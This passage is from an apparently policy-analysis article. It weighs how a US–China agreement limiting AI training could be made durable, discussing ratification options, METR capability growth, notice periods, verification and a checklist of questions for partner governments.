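A nonbinding instrument would have the same legal limits, but the two governments could start at once, and a few large companies might cooperate. Finke cites a discussion at the 2026 World Economic Forum in which the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Companies that want to slow down together might welcome a request from the president. The slowdown would then last as long as every company cooperated.

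For this promise, the congressional-executive agreement looks like the best of the four options. It needs fewer senators than a treaty, and it alone could put a working limit into American law with one set of votes. If opponents filibustered, it would need 60 senators, almost certainly including some from both parties, which would give it some of a treaty's political weight. The House might be the greater obstacle. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans have pressed Trump to back cheap American models because they see China's growing market share as a threat.

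### Eight months in AI

The Senate approved New START relatively quickly, but it still took eight and a half months after Barack Obama signed the treaty, which is long enough for AI to change a great deal.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the "time horizon" of leading models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. If the trend continued for *m* months, time horizons would grow by a factor of 2 to the power *m*/3.6.

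| Precedent | Months from signing to the vote or approving law | Growth in time horizon at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | 4.2 | About 2 times |
| New START, 2010 | 8.5 | About 5 times |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996–1999 | 36.6 | More than 1,000 times |

The last figure relies on too long an extrapolation to be taken literally. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, and a fivefold increase in the time horizon does not make a model five times as dangerous. But even by the New START figure, negotiators would be designing limits for models much weaker than those that existed when the Senate voted.

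Even if nobody exceeded a treaty's ceiling on computing power, better algorithms and training data would keep improving AI models, as Finke notes. A ceiling that seemed strict at signing could therefore be too loose by the time it took effect, and the two countries might want to lower it. If the ceiling were in the treaty's main text, lowering it could require a new Senate vote.

Negotiators could put the numerical limits in an annex that the parties can adjust. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, for example, can tighten its schedules for phasing out chemicals without ratifying it again. But senators would have to consent in advance to limits they had not seen, which is hard to reconcile with the desire for certainty that led the Senate to reject the test ban treaty.

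The two governments could also keep to the limit while they waited for approval, as the United States did for fourteen years with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Delay in the Senate would then do less harm. However, companies might be less willing than the army was to keep to the limit during the wait, particularly if they expected the Senate to reject the treaty.

### Firmer promises at home

To make the commitment more durable, a president could ask Congress for a second kind of law, modelled on the 2023 NATO statute, forbidding withdrawal without Congress's consent. Such a law would make leaving politically harder. But the Justice Department maintains that Congress has no power to pass it, and no court has ruled on the NATO statute, so a partner would be relying on an untested law to restrain a president who had already decided to leave. A statute containing the training limit itself would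 be more useful, because it would not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

Neither law is likely unless senators of both parties have had a part in the agreement. In 1999 Jon Kyl collected enough pledges to defeat the test ban treaty before its supporters knew he was counting votes. A president negotiating on AI could start counting votes earlier and try to learn what would satisfy the likely leaders of the opposition while the text could still change. The Senate set a precedent in 1985 when it created a bipartisan group to follow the nuclear talks in Geneva. It approved the INF Treaty easily three years later, though Reagan's support would have won over many Republicans in any case.

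For an AI agreement, the most valuable people to consult would be the Republicans who have written laws against Chinese access to American chips. If Cotton or Ricketts said a limit served American interests, others could support it without looking soft on China. But senators who are consulted can leak, and they can accept concessions and still vote no, as Kyl did on New START. Many will also have left office before a long agreement ends.

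Rules for companies could put the promise into everyday practice. If Congress authorized it, the Commerce Department could require a licence for any training run above a certain size and publish how many it granted. Officials would learn how to check data centres, and companies would build the limit into their plans. After a few years, some firms might want the rules to stay, because they had already paid to comply and did not want rivals to avoid the same expense.

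Others would fight the rules from the start. Roll Call reports that groups representing most of the big AI companies, though not Anthropic, lobbied hard against the chip bills. One letter argued that even the impression of growing government control over American technology was harmful. An administration that agreed could raise the threshold, grant every licence or repeal the rules. Rules can therefore usefully supplement a statute, but they are a poor replacement for one.

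### Terms that limit the damage

A partner can also ask for an agreement that will do less harm if the United States leaves, such as one that moves in small, matching steps. Each country might seal a tenth of its most powerful chips under inspection, confirm that the other has done the same, and then seal another tenth. If one side broke the agreement, the other could unseal its chips, much as Iran could restart its stored centrifuges.

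But a country could not recover the months it had gone without training, and a model that the other side had trained in secret would still exist. Every step would also give the two sides a reason to argue about who had broken the agreement first, a question Iran and the United States had no way to settle in 2026. The parties to an AI agreement would need a standing body to settle such disputes before they sealed the first chip.

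Short terms are another protection. Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would have to address AI escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire. Finke surveyed major arms control and environmental agreements and found that none set specific conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly cover early withdrawal by a member.

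Finke's plan deals well with uncertainty about AI but less well with American elections. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so an agreement signed in March 2027 would spend less than two of its five years under the president who made it. The agreement would lapse unless the parties renewed it, so a president who disliked it could let it expire without withdrawing or breaking any promise. Finke also warns that companies could get ready to expand once it ends, and that the renewal decision would attract lobbying.

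Negotiators could make renewal easier for the United States. New START allowed the two presidents to extend it once for up to five years, and Biden did so in 2021 without another Senate vote. An AI agreement could go further and continue automatically unless a party objected. That would reassure partners, but a limit with no fixed end date might deter some of the senators needed to approve it.

Notice periods involve the same trade-off. Finke recommends letting a country leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events have occurred. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement starts building a data centre large enough to catch up. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member could leave in time to stay ahead.

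Four months' notice would offer much less protection from a change of president. If a president took office on 20 January and gave notice that day, the United States would be out of the agreement by 20 May. At METR's rate, time horizons would slightly more than double in that time. The notice would also be shorter than in most agreements. A partner that needed a year to expand its own data centres would be at a disadvantage for the rest of that year.

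| Agreement | Notice required to leave |
|---|---|
| New START | 3 months |
| Finke's proposed AI agreement | 4 months |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year, and none allowed in the first 3 years |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years, with no exit before the end of 1936 |

The Paris Agreement's withdrawal clause delayed the first American exit until the day after the president lost re-election. A similar clause in an AI agreement could give voters or Congress time to intervene. But it would also bind a government that had come to believe the agreement's limit was dangerous. Finke expects governments' views of AI to change faster than their views on most subjects. Such a government might cheat instead of waiting.

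Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up. Leaving early would then probably breach international law, which might deter some presidents. But Henry Kissinger and many senators opposed the test ban treaty partly because they thought it would be too hard to leave, even though it had a withdrawal clause. A treaty without one would almost certainly face more opposition.

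Supporters and sceptics of a binding deal agree most on the need for verification. The 17 senators asked for it, and R Street opposes such a deal largely because it thinks verification would fail. Cotton's proposal to track the location of chips is meant to stop smuggling, but it could also form part of a verification system. Knowing where the chips are would help inspectors find unreported data centres, but not determine what the chips were doing.

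Good verification would reveal a breach sooner and let a partner stop its own concessions earlier, but it cannot keep a president in an agreement. The United States left the 2015 Iran deal while inspectors were confirming that Iran was complying.

Some researchers cited by Finke have proposed a technical way around this problem. Member countries would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could stop the others' development by withholding its key. The system would not depend on American elections, because a president who announced a withdrawal would still be unable to restart the data centres. Nobody has built such a system, and Finke's recommendations assume that it does not exist. Adopting it would also require the Senate's approval, and few senators would vote to let Beijing switch off American computers.

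Finke expects that, without such a system, a great power would keep to the limit mainly to avoid damaging its reputation. The American record gives partners reason to treat that as weak protection, because presidents have left agreements on climate, arms control and Iran and evidently considered the consequences acceptable.

### Questions to ask of an American offer

A government that receives an American proposal on AI could ask:

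- **Is there a written text?** Have both governments published the same one, and do their officials describe it in the same way?
- **Which form will it take, and why?** If the president wants to avoid a vote, has anyone counted senators, or is the Senate only an excuse?
- **Who in the other party supports it?** A named senator who would be influential under the next president is worth more than a general assurance of bipartisan goodwill.
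- **What would stop an American company from exceeding the limit tomorrow?** If the answer is a statute, who can waive it? If the answer is a rule or a voluntary pledge, how quickly could it disappear?
- **Does the limit cover the government's own models?** Who may inspect those of the armed forces and the intelligence agencies?
- **How much of the agreement falls after the next inauguration?** Have the likely candidates said what they would do with it?
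- **What happens at the end of the term if nobody acts?** An agreement that lapses by default gives an unfriendly president an easy way out.
- **How long would it take to restart a programme that had been held back?** The notice period should be at least that long.
- **Which concessions are impossible to take back?** These should come last, after the United States has taken steps that would be costly for it to reverse.
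- **Who decides whether someone has broken the agreement?** What evidence would they use, and what may the other side do while they decide?
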